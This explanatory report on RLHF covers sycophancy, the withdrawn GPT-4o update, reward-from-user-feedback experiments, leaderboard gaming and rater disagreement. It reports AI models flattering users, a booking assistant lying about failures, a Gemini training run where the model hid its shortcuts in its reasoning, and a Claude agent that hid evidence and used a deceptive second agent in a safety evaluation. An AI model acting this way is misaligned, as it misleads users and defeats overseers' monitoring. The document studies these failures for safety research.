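Replacing the rater's judgement with an automatic detector has not worked either. A probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) was almost perfect at detecting faulty code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Wen and colleagues found that it did little better than chance on the models from the RLHF experiment.

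Assistance of this kind helps people see errors. It does less to counter a preference for agreement, because a user who wants support in a quarrel may reject an accurate critique for the same reason they would reject a critical answer.

### Changing the training data

Another approach is to add training examples that discourage sycophancy, without changing the raters. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that training on simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy. It is hard to know whether such data removes the behaviour or only the signs of it that a test can detect.

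Williams and colleagues mixed existing safety datasets into the training of their simulated assistants. In the counselling setting, harmful behaviour hardly fell, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. Scores on public sycophancy and toxicity tests still improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked. The datasets covered safety in general, and examples that target the specific harmful behaviour might do better.

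The team also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking at all, which the filter did not catch.

Changing the reward model's input or training data may be easier. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Without retraining, the reward model then selected fewer sycophantic responses, though still many more than a perfect judge would have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing the comparisons so that raters' preference for agreement is not concentrated in cases where the user is wrong, but they have not yet trained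 a model on such data.

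## What deployed assistants have shown

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and then, on 2 May, in the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' approval, and users in a trial before the release had also approved of the updated model.

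### The rewards behind the GPT-4o update

OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

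OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, so the new reward probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Adding a reward can have this result even if the old reward is unchanged. OpenAI did not publish how it weighted its rewards, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction 0.5 above agreement with a user's mistake, the thumbs reward scores agreement 1 point above the correction, and training uses a weighted average of the two. The base policy agrees 30% of the time and β = 0.25. If the thumbs reward has no weight, the trained policy agrees 5% of the time. This rises to 16% if the thumbs reward has a fifth of the weight, and to 39% if it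 has two fifths, which is more than before training.

### Why the checks missed it

Before a release, OpenAI tested the model offline on fixed sets of questions, had expert testers talk with it, and ran safety tests and a small trial with users. The April update generally did well on the offline tests. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. None of the required checks measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

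In the user trial, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of people and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their instructions did not mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

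The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training on thumbs ratings makes a model more agreeable and users like agreement, the ratings in a trial will rise too. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model's behaviour by standards drawn from the Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of how it intends its models to behave.

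OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday realized that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and this quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to expert testers, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

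In its first account, OpenAI also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback. This resembles the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues tested, but it still relies on approval, and a user may stay satisfied for months with advice that harmed someone else. The company also said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour, and later sought public input on its model rules.

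### What a developer's account can establish about causes

The timing is good evidence that the update caused the change in behaviour, because the problem appeared with the new version and OpenAI considered the old one more balanced. The evidence is much weaker on which part of the update was responsible, because several parts changed at once. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes only that each change "may have played a part". To separate the causes, it would need to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and neither account reports doing so.

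The first account attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, while the second describes an interaction between several changes. They are compatible, but the first gives a simpler cause than the company believed a few days later. Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* also criticises the first as "paper thin".

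A developer has reasons to present a failure as a technical accident that it has now fixed. Some statements in OpenAI's second account are more credible because they embarrass the company, especially the admission that it released the model despite testers' doubts. Outsiders can check public claims against conduct, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) sets out to do, but they cannot test the company's explanation of the cause without the training data and reward weights.

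### Heart reactions as a reward

Meta ran a better-controlled test of user approval on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying only the weight of a reward based on users' reactions, and then randomly assigned users to the versions.

The signal was a heart emoji that users could attach to a response. Only about one response in a thousand received one. The team chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of responses with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who give hearts on their first day may already be more enthusiastic.

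A smaller model learned to predict hearts from a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart. The model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with how ten earlier versions of the chatbot had performed with users. None of those versions had trained directly on the score, so the correlation does not show that the score would remain reliable once a policy started to optimise it.

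Training combined the heart reward with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both based on comparisons by expert raters. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions. Each version then handled at least a million prompts from the public.

| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
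| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Both versions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The gains were largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Response length did not cause the gains, since the average length changed by no more than 2%.

As a side effect, the models learned to say goodbye, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. Han and colleagues did not see this repetition at the lower weight.

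Ending conversations early can also inflate the measured gain, because the test counted hearts per response. Suppose one conversation in a hundred ends with a heart and the average conversation has ten responses, which gives one heart per thousand responses. If the model shortens the average conversation to eight responses and people leave as many hearts as before, the rate rises by 25%. Hearts per conversation would be a better measure of whether users were more pleased.

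The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller one is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1% to 19%, and is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many of them.

The helpfulness score fell by 16% in the version with the 28% gain, although Han and colleagues describe that gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness. They preferred the lower weight, which kept most of the helpfulness. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a goodbye in the middle of a conversation would not be rewarded, but they left this for later work.

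Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about causes than the GPT-4o accounts. The heart reward caused the extra hearts and goodbyes. The test did not measure whether the cheerful versions were better for people. The largest gains came in emotional conversations, where the experiments on users' behaviour suggest that people can approve of responses that do not benefit them.

### Public voting leaderboards

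Developers also compete for approval on public leaderboards. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which turns its users' votes into an Elo score for each model. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that voters do not know which models they are comparing, so they cannot favour a brand. Developers can still study what voters like, and the paper warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

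*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena had allowed a small group of companies to test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of their preferred version. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of votes against the lower-scoring model.

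The procedure is best-of-n applied to whole models, with voters' preferences as the reward. If ten scores follow a bell curve, the highest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, and part of that advantage is luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this on the real site by submitting several private versions, and found that a developer could gain even when the versions were identical. A score inflated by luck misleads readers of the leaderboard but does not change how any model behaves.

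When the versions differ, however, picking the winner also selects for whatever the voters like, which is a form of tuning even if no vote enters a training set. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters favour misplaced validation, so a developer who kept the most popular of ten versions could unintentionally select for it. This would raise the published score, so the problem would not be visible there.

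### Human preferences among other rewards

User approval is now one of several rewards that OpenAI describes using to train ChatGPT. The others are meant to assess whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec. A program can check some answers for correctness, and the Model Spec supplies written principles. Human preferences enter most directly through the reward for answers that users like. OpenAI adds that each reward "has its quirks" and that the choice of rewards and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

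That description dates from May 2025, and newer documents do not necessarily say more about the balance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers one of the company's most capable models, devotes about one page to model training and at least thirty to the risk of losing control of a model. The pages on risk include tests for cheating and for "specification gaming" (satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose). An account of a model's behaviour is useful, but it is no substitute for the weights in determining whether users' approval caused that behaviour.

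Several rewards help only if some measure what the others don't. In Meta's test, a drop in the helpfulness score showed the downside of the heart reward. At OpenAI, the primary reward had limited sycophancy until other changes outweighed it.

### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Google's experience in 2026 shows how a penalty in training can hide a problem from developers. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for earning the reward without doing the task properly accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

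By the end of the run, the model wrote about shortcuts much less but did not take fewer of them. According to a passage of Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

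If the indicators track real shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number not mentioned in the written reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who relied on that reasoning would have missed most of the growth and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

A comparison run suggests that the penalty was responsible. When the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate throughout training. Both were small research runs, and neither was used to train a production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

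As in the examples by Lang and colleagues, training on a partial view rewarded the policy for hiding its faults. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Without that penalty, the reasoning is more useful as evidence, though even at the start of the run the policy left more than a tenth of its shortcuts unmentioned.

### Christiano's warning and Google's risk assessment

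Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that began modern RLHF, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 and warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and control events as humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

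*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes an event where a speaker argued that RLHF gives a model an incentive to get a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people. Geoffrey Hinton, who also spoke there, said that getting answers people like does not ensure that a system pursues the goals its developers intended. More capable models will find more ways to raise the score that their developers did not foresee, including deceiving the people who grade them.

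Christiano's main example was a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. While working on a challenge, a Claude agent (a version of Anthropic's model that can act on its own) posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the people maintaining the code got in its way, the agent hid evidence of its actions. According to Field, it also created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to persuade a maintainer that the request was reasonable.

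This is more serious than a chatbot that says goodbye too often, because the agent deceived people to get past them. But it is weaker evidence about human approval in particular, because the agent was trying to complete a task, and developers often train that ability with automatic checks. The example therefore supports a worry about training for scores in general. The deployed cases above show that models exploit weaknesses in a reward. The takeover argument also requires that a model has come to value high scores as a goal it would pursue against its developers' wishes, and these cases do not show that.

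Google's own assessment of Gemini 4 Argon is more reassuring about the present. Dragan and Popa report that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit this, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Google also did not find that AI was significantly speeding up AI research overall. This is relevant to Christiano's forecast, which involves an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

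The two assessments can both be right, since Google examined one existing model and Christiano is predicting how stronger ones will behave. Neither source is disinterested. Google was assessing its own product, and Christiano has recently joined OpenAI's board, though Patel (2026) notes in *Paul Christiano* that he gives his views in the interview as a private citizen. Good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence if a model can tell that it is being tested, because training for high scores would reward it for behaving well specifically during tests.

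They differ most over how long better grading will be enough. In the interview with Patel, Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will themselves find a solution in time.

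## Surveys of what raters prefer and how far they disagree

Better grading helps only if people agree on which responses are good. In the main RLHF projects, two people comparing the same responses agreed roughly 60–80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers have since run larger surveys to find out how much of this disagreement reflects differences in who the raters are and what they value.

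### Who the raters were and how often they agreed

The InstructGPT contractors were a small and unusual group. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that about 53% were Southeast Asian and 17% American, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a university degree. OpenAI published no comparable information about the raters for GPT-4. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers, and the selected group agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group hired without this screening. Even the researchers on the earlier summarisation project agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons, so careless contractors cannot fully explain the disagreement.

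Anthropic took a looser approach for its HH-RLHF dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The company hired crowdworkers in the United States, let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and judged them by their writing rather than by the responses they chose. At first, about 20 people produced 80% of the data. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time.

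Training can raise agreement a good deal. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, 70 full-time raters at first disagreed with the researchers about what made a response harmless, especially on topics such as gun control. After the team revised its criteria, agreement rose over two months from 60–70% to 88–92%. The raters had learned to apply the researchers' standard, but their own views on gun control may not have changed.

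Raw agreement rates also don't show how disagreement is distributed across comparisons. If a share $p$ of raters would choose the first of two responses, two randomly chosen raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 73% could therefore mean that raters split about 84 to 16 on every comparison. It could also mean that they are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, in which case a social variant would matter a great deal for the divided comparisons and not at all for the unanimous ones. Distinguishing these cases requires several people to rate the same pair. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one rater each, because more would have cost too much.

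Some apparent disagreement comes from bad data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested an open reward model on the HH-RLHF comparisons it had trained on, and in 26% of them the model gave the higher score to the response the rater had rejected. GPT-4 also labeled the pairs, and its labels matched the human rater's on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training on this data, but on only 34% of those it had ranked wrongly both times. Ambiguous or mistaken labels probably explain part of this, though two language models can also share a bias. The reward model was also a DeBERTa, so response length may have affected its scores.

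### PRISM: the same models, rated around the world

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the US and UK censuses. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something people in their community would dispute. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

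When asked in advance what mattered in a language model, participants agreed on factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which received average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were far more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values (mean 54, standard deviation 26). Ratings still differed when people asked the same thing, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked some version of "Does God exist?"

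The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model placed seven spots lower among participants in Asia, and another placed seven spots higher among participants in Africa. These shifts are only suggestive, because rankings from random samples of 100 people were already noisy. The models date from 2023, so their order no longer matters, but the effect of the choice of raters might still matter.

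Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Larger groups mostly chose better, and a group drawn from one part of the population tended to choose worse for the rest. Averages could hide this. For example, a group of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the US population as a whole than a representative group did, but worse for people who were not white.

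US participants chose even the most popular model only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three other models picked at random, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model will satisfy everyone. That is probably right, but this figure is weak evidence for it, because participants wrote different prompts and a model may answer some prompts well and others badly. People with identical tastes could therefore also have chosen different models.

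### Preferences that more ratings cannot reveal

A survey of ratings can only find preferences that the available responses let people express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) shows how much this leaves out. The researchers, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts and showed each participant 20 of them, with four responses to choose from for each prompt. One response was a Llama model's default answer. The other three came from a hand-edited set, in which two responses took opposite sides on some dimension of values and one was balanced.

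The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced responses but spread widely in all directions.

The team then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same dimensions. In English, nearly all fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people had preferences at least as secular and self-expressive as those of the least secular and self-expressive model. The gap was smaller in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

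The 41% figure may overstate the mismatch, because people chose from responses written to include both extremes while the models could write anything, and because the main analysis dropped every case in which a participant preferred the default Llama answer. But the evidence that the models' answers were narrow does not depend on that comparison. When the models wrote four responses to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%.

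This is a problem for RLHF because of how reward models learn. Suppose a rater's score for a response is $q + \theta t$, where $q$ is its general quality, $t$ is how traditional it is, and $\theta$ is how much the rater likes that. Under Bradley–Terry, the rater's choice between two responses depends on

$$(q_1 - q_2) + \theta\,(t_1 - t_2).$$

If both responses are equally secular, $t_1 - t_2$ is zero and $\theta$ disappears, so no number of ratings of that pair would help estimate it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user writing "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, but their choices cannot show this if every candidate is secular. Raising the sampling temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording does not mean more varied values.

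Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which makes a response less likely to appear if a similar one is already in the set. They did this by asking one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%. In training tests with simulated raters, this worked much better than sampling independently from 21 different models. The models could evidently write the missing responses but did not do so by default. The method still depends on which values the model includes when asked for diversity, so it can miss some viewpoints.

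Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset whose design also makes disagreement easier to study:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

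The last row matters most here because ten people rated the same prompt, which lets researchers see whether a 70% preference is typical of that prompt or an average over several very different prompts. However, the raters were paid workers, and only a subset is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, so the dataset is less representative than the survey of 15,000.

### Models' opinions compared with those of the public

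Opinion polls offer another way to measure whose views a model reflects. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) covers nine models and 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. The probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers were compared with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they are at opposite ends of the scale. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model always answers "a fair amount", one step away, the model scores 0.67.

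All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. Models trained on human feedback were often further from the public than models trained without it. The table compares OpenAI's davinci, a base model, with text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF.

| Political group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
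| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The later model leaned towards liberals, but its answers matched those of every group, including liberals, less closely than davinci's did. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, while liberals disagree with each other. For example, it gave Joe Biden 99% approval, which Santurkar and colleagues liken to a caricature. We would expect this if optimisation exaggerates moderate preferences, as it does at small β.

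The scores somewhat overstate how well base models match people's opinions. A model that guessed evenly among four answers could never score below 0.5, whatever people thought, so part of davinci's advantage may come from spreading its answers evenly. The skew in the models' opinions roughly matched the published make-up of the InstructGPT raters, who were young and educated and included almost nobody over 65, one of the groups the models represented worst. This is only a correlation, since OpenAI did not disclose who rated its commercial models.

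In a more recent paper, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the link between training data and opinions. They trained three open models on answers to the Pew questions, varying the share that came from each of two opposing groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Under every training method, the models' answers to questions covered in training were more lopsided than the data. The effect was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering. The team used only each group's majority answer, so the experiment cannot show what happens to disagreement within a group.

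*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which five GPT models all expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models which country to answer for brought their expressed values closer to those of its population in 71–81% of countries.

Santurkar and colleagues found that such instructions helped only modestly. Current models do better. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 predicted the direction in which a group differed from the national average in about 79–83% of cases, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. Predicting the direction of a difference is easier than predicting its size, but the result fits Zhang and colleagues' view that models know how people differ but don't vary their answers by default.

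### People who disagree with themselves

A social variant should not treat every inconsistent rating as a minority opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where the same person had rated very similar material more than once. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 such pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, they differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. One PRISM participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm score of 100 and a reworded version a score of 0.

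Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several causes. Some people have no opinion and answer anyway, as political scientists have found in polls since the 1960s. Others form an opinion on the spot, based on what the wording brings to mind. People may also understand the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they can disagree even though each is consistent, and a better question would help more than a better voting rule.

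Such errors did not average out in PluriHarms, where the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts may not have been better, because someone who rates almost everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering may keep strict raters rather than thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model, and accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

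### Three roles for a rater

If the remaining disagreement is real and stable, what a developer should do with it depends on why the developer asked raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence about something the designers do not know, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public. The evidence can concern a fact or the public's opinions, and the two call for different methods.

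Suppose a user asks an assistant to quote a popular song lyric that contains a slur. Six of ten raters would allow it and four would not. The table applies Coyne's criteria to this case.

| Rater's role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who tend to agree with the designers | Does this fit company policy? | Against answers written by the designers | Majority verdict, which the designers can overrule |
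| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge, including those the slur targets | Given what you know, would this cause harm? | By agreement between raters | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | By how well the sample represents the public | Keep the percentage |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the assistant be able to quote this? | By whether the selection was fair | A rule people can accept as fair, such as majority vote |

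If the raters are extending company policy, the split means some have misunderstood it and the company should train them, much as the BeaverTails team did. If they are giving evidence of harm, the majority is a good guide only when raters judge independently and are right more often than not. With 11 independent raters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time, but this falls to 25% if a shared blind spot reduces each rater's accuracy to 40%. In a study of public opinion, the 60–40 split is the finding, and reducing it to "allowed" discards information. If the raters have the authority to decide, their vote settles the matter even if the designers think they chose wrongly, though fairness may require giving extra weight to the people the slur targets.

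High agreement is therefore not always desirable. A developer who recruits a representative sample defeats its purpose by removing everyone who disagrees with the researchers. Coyne classes the Anthropic project as mainly evidence and InstructGPT as mainly extension, since OpenAI selected raters for agreement and answered their questions about difficult cases. Both projects mixed the two roles to some extent. InstructGPT's instructions called for responses that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying by whose standard, and Coyne suggests that such vagueness may explain some of the low agreement in the field.

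Coyne recommends that designers decide on tone, knowledgeable people check facts, and the public decide how a model handles political controversy. Running separate procedures would cost more, and somebody must still decide how to weigh their results against each other. A company that grants the authority role can also usually take it back. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies that can overrule them. Kirk and colleagues are less optimistic about participation in practice, since the people who provide feedback rarely share in the profits or control what happens to their answers.

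### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that developers should not aim at preferences at all. They argue that a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it, and that some values have no common scale on which a single score could weigh them. They add that the theory of rational choice requires preferences to be consistent but not acceptable, so a consistent desire for something cruel would satisfy it. They propose instead that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

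The surveys give this objection some support. PRISM participants could give an answer the same high score because it was kind, because it was accurate or because it matched their politics. Kirk and colleagues doubt that satisfying people's preferences is the same as serving their well-being, and they mention participants who wanted human-like models despite evidence that such models can cause harm.

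A defender of preference data can reply that someone still has to judge how a standard applies to each case. "Be respectful", for example, does not settle whether to quote the song. Comparisons are a practical way to collect those judgements. Stakeholders will also disagree about the standards, and settling that requires a fair way to combine their views, which is the same problem that preferences raised.

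The reply is a strong argument against abandoning human judgements but a weaker one against changing the question raters are asked. Asking which response better meets an agreed standard produces the same kind of data as asking which one they like, and it fits Coyne's evidence role. Asking what raters like is still reasonable for tone or style, where there may be nothing to get right beyond what people enjoy.

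## Proofs about combining many people's preferences

Whoever sets the standards for an AI system needs a rule for combining people's views. Ordinary reward modelling implicitly uses the Borda count, an 18th-century voting method, to rank responses. Social choice theorists have long studied this method, so they knew many of its faults before anyone applied it to language models.

### Reward modelling as an election

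Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the reward scores fitted in RLHF rank responses by their Borda score, the average chance that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. The theorem concerns a single prompt, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. The key identity goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

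Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of choices that favour $y$ over $z$, and count a comparison of a response with itself as a tie. The proof has three steps:

1. Raising the score $r(y)$ slightly changes the loss on the pair $y, z$ at the rate $\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - P(y \succ z)$, which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one.
2. At the best fit, these differences average to zero over the alternatives $z$. The average predicted win rate of each response therefore equals its average actual win rate:
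$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$
3. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response has a higher score exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model matches each response's overall win rate but can mispredict how often one response beats another. Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank A over B over C, and the other 45 rank B over C over A. The table compares these raters' preferences with the model's predictions.

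| Contest | Raters' preference | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% for A | 37% for A |
| A against C | 55% for A | 73% for A |
| B against C | 100% for B | 82% for B |

A beats both B and C by majority vote, yet B gets the highest score. B's win rates against its two opponents sum to 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45, while A's sum to 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. A policy that starts from an even split and trains on these scores at β = 0.25 would answer with B 89% of the time. If the developer removes C, which every rater ranks below B, A beats B by 55 to 45 and the same training produces a policy that answers with A 69% of the time.

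B wins only if C makes up more than a tenth of the responses that serve as opponents. The result therefore depends on how often the developer's model generated an answer that nobody ranks first. DPO's result depends on this too, because under the same conditions it reaches the same policy as RLHF. Reducing each comparison to a majority vote before fitting would make A the winner, because the method would then follow the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each response wins.

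B is not obviously the wrong winner, because every rater places it first or second, whereas 45 place A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and note the classic complaint that this gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones. A better rule would not remove every fault of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning people's rankings into a collective ranking can always ignore irrelevant options and respect unanimous preferences without making one person a dictator.

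### Near-duplicate responses

Developers usually sample the responses for comparison from a language model, which often gives the same answer in different words. These repetitions can change the winner. If the model in the example produced nine wordings of B and one each of A and C, A would win, because the copies of B would mostly be compared with each other and less often with C, which B always beats.

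Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose that when a developer adds a near-copy of a response, a reward model should give the copy almost the same score as the original and barely change all the other scores. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit does not satisfy this condition.

Their solution is to give less weight to responses that resemble many others. The method places responses in a space where similar texts lie close together, and weights each response by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. It then multiplies the training loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses. Nine wordings of B would together get roughly the weight that one would have had alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to near-copies if raters' preferences change smoothly across the space. They also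 tested it on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the raters, and adding copies changed the weighted scores much less than the standard ones.

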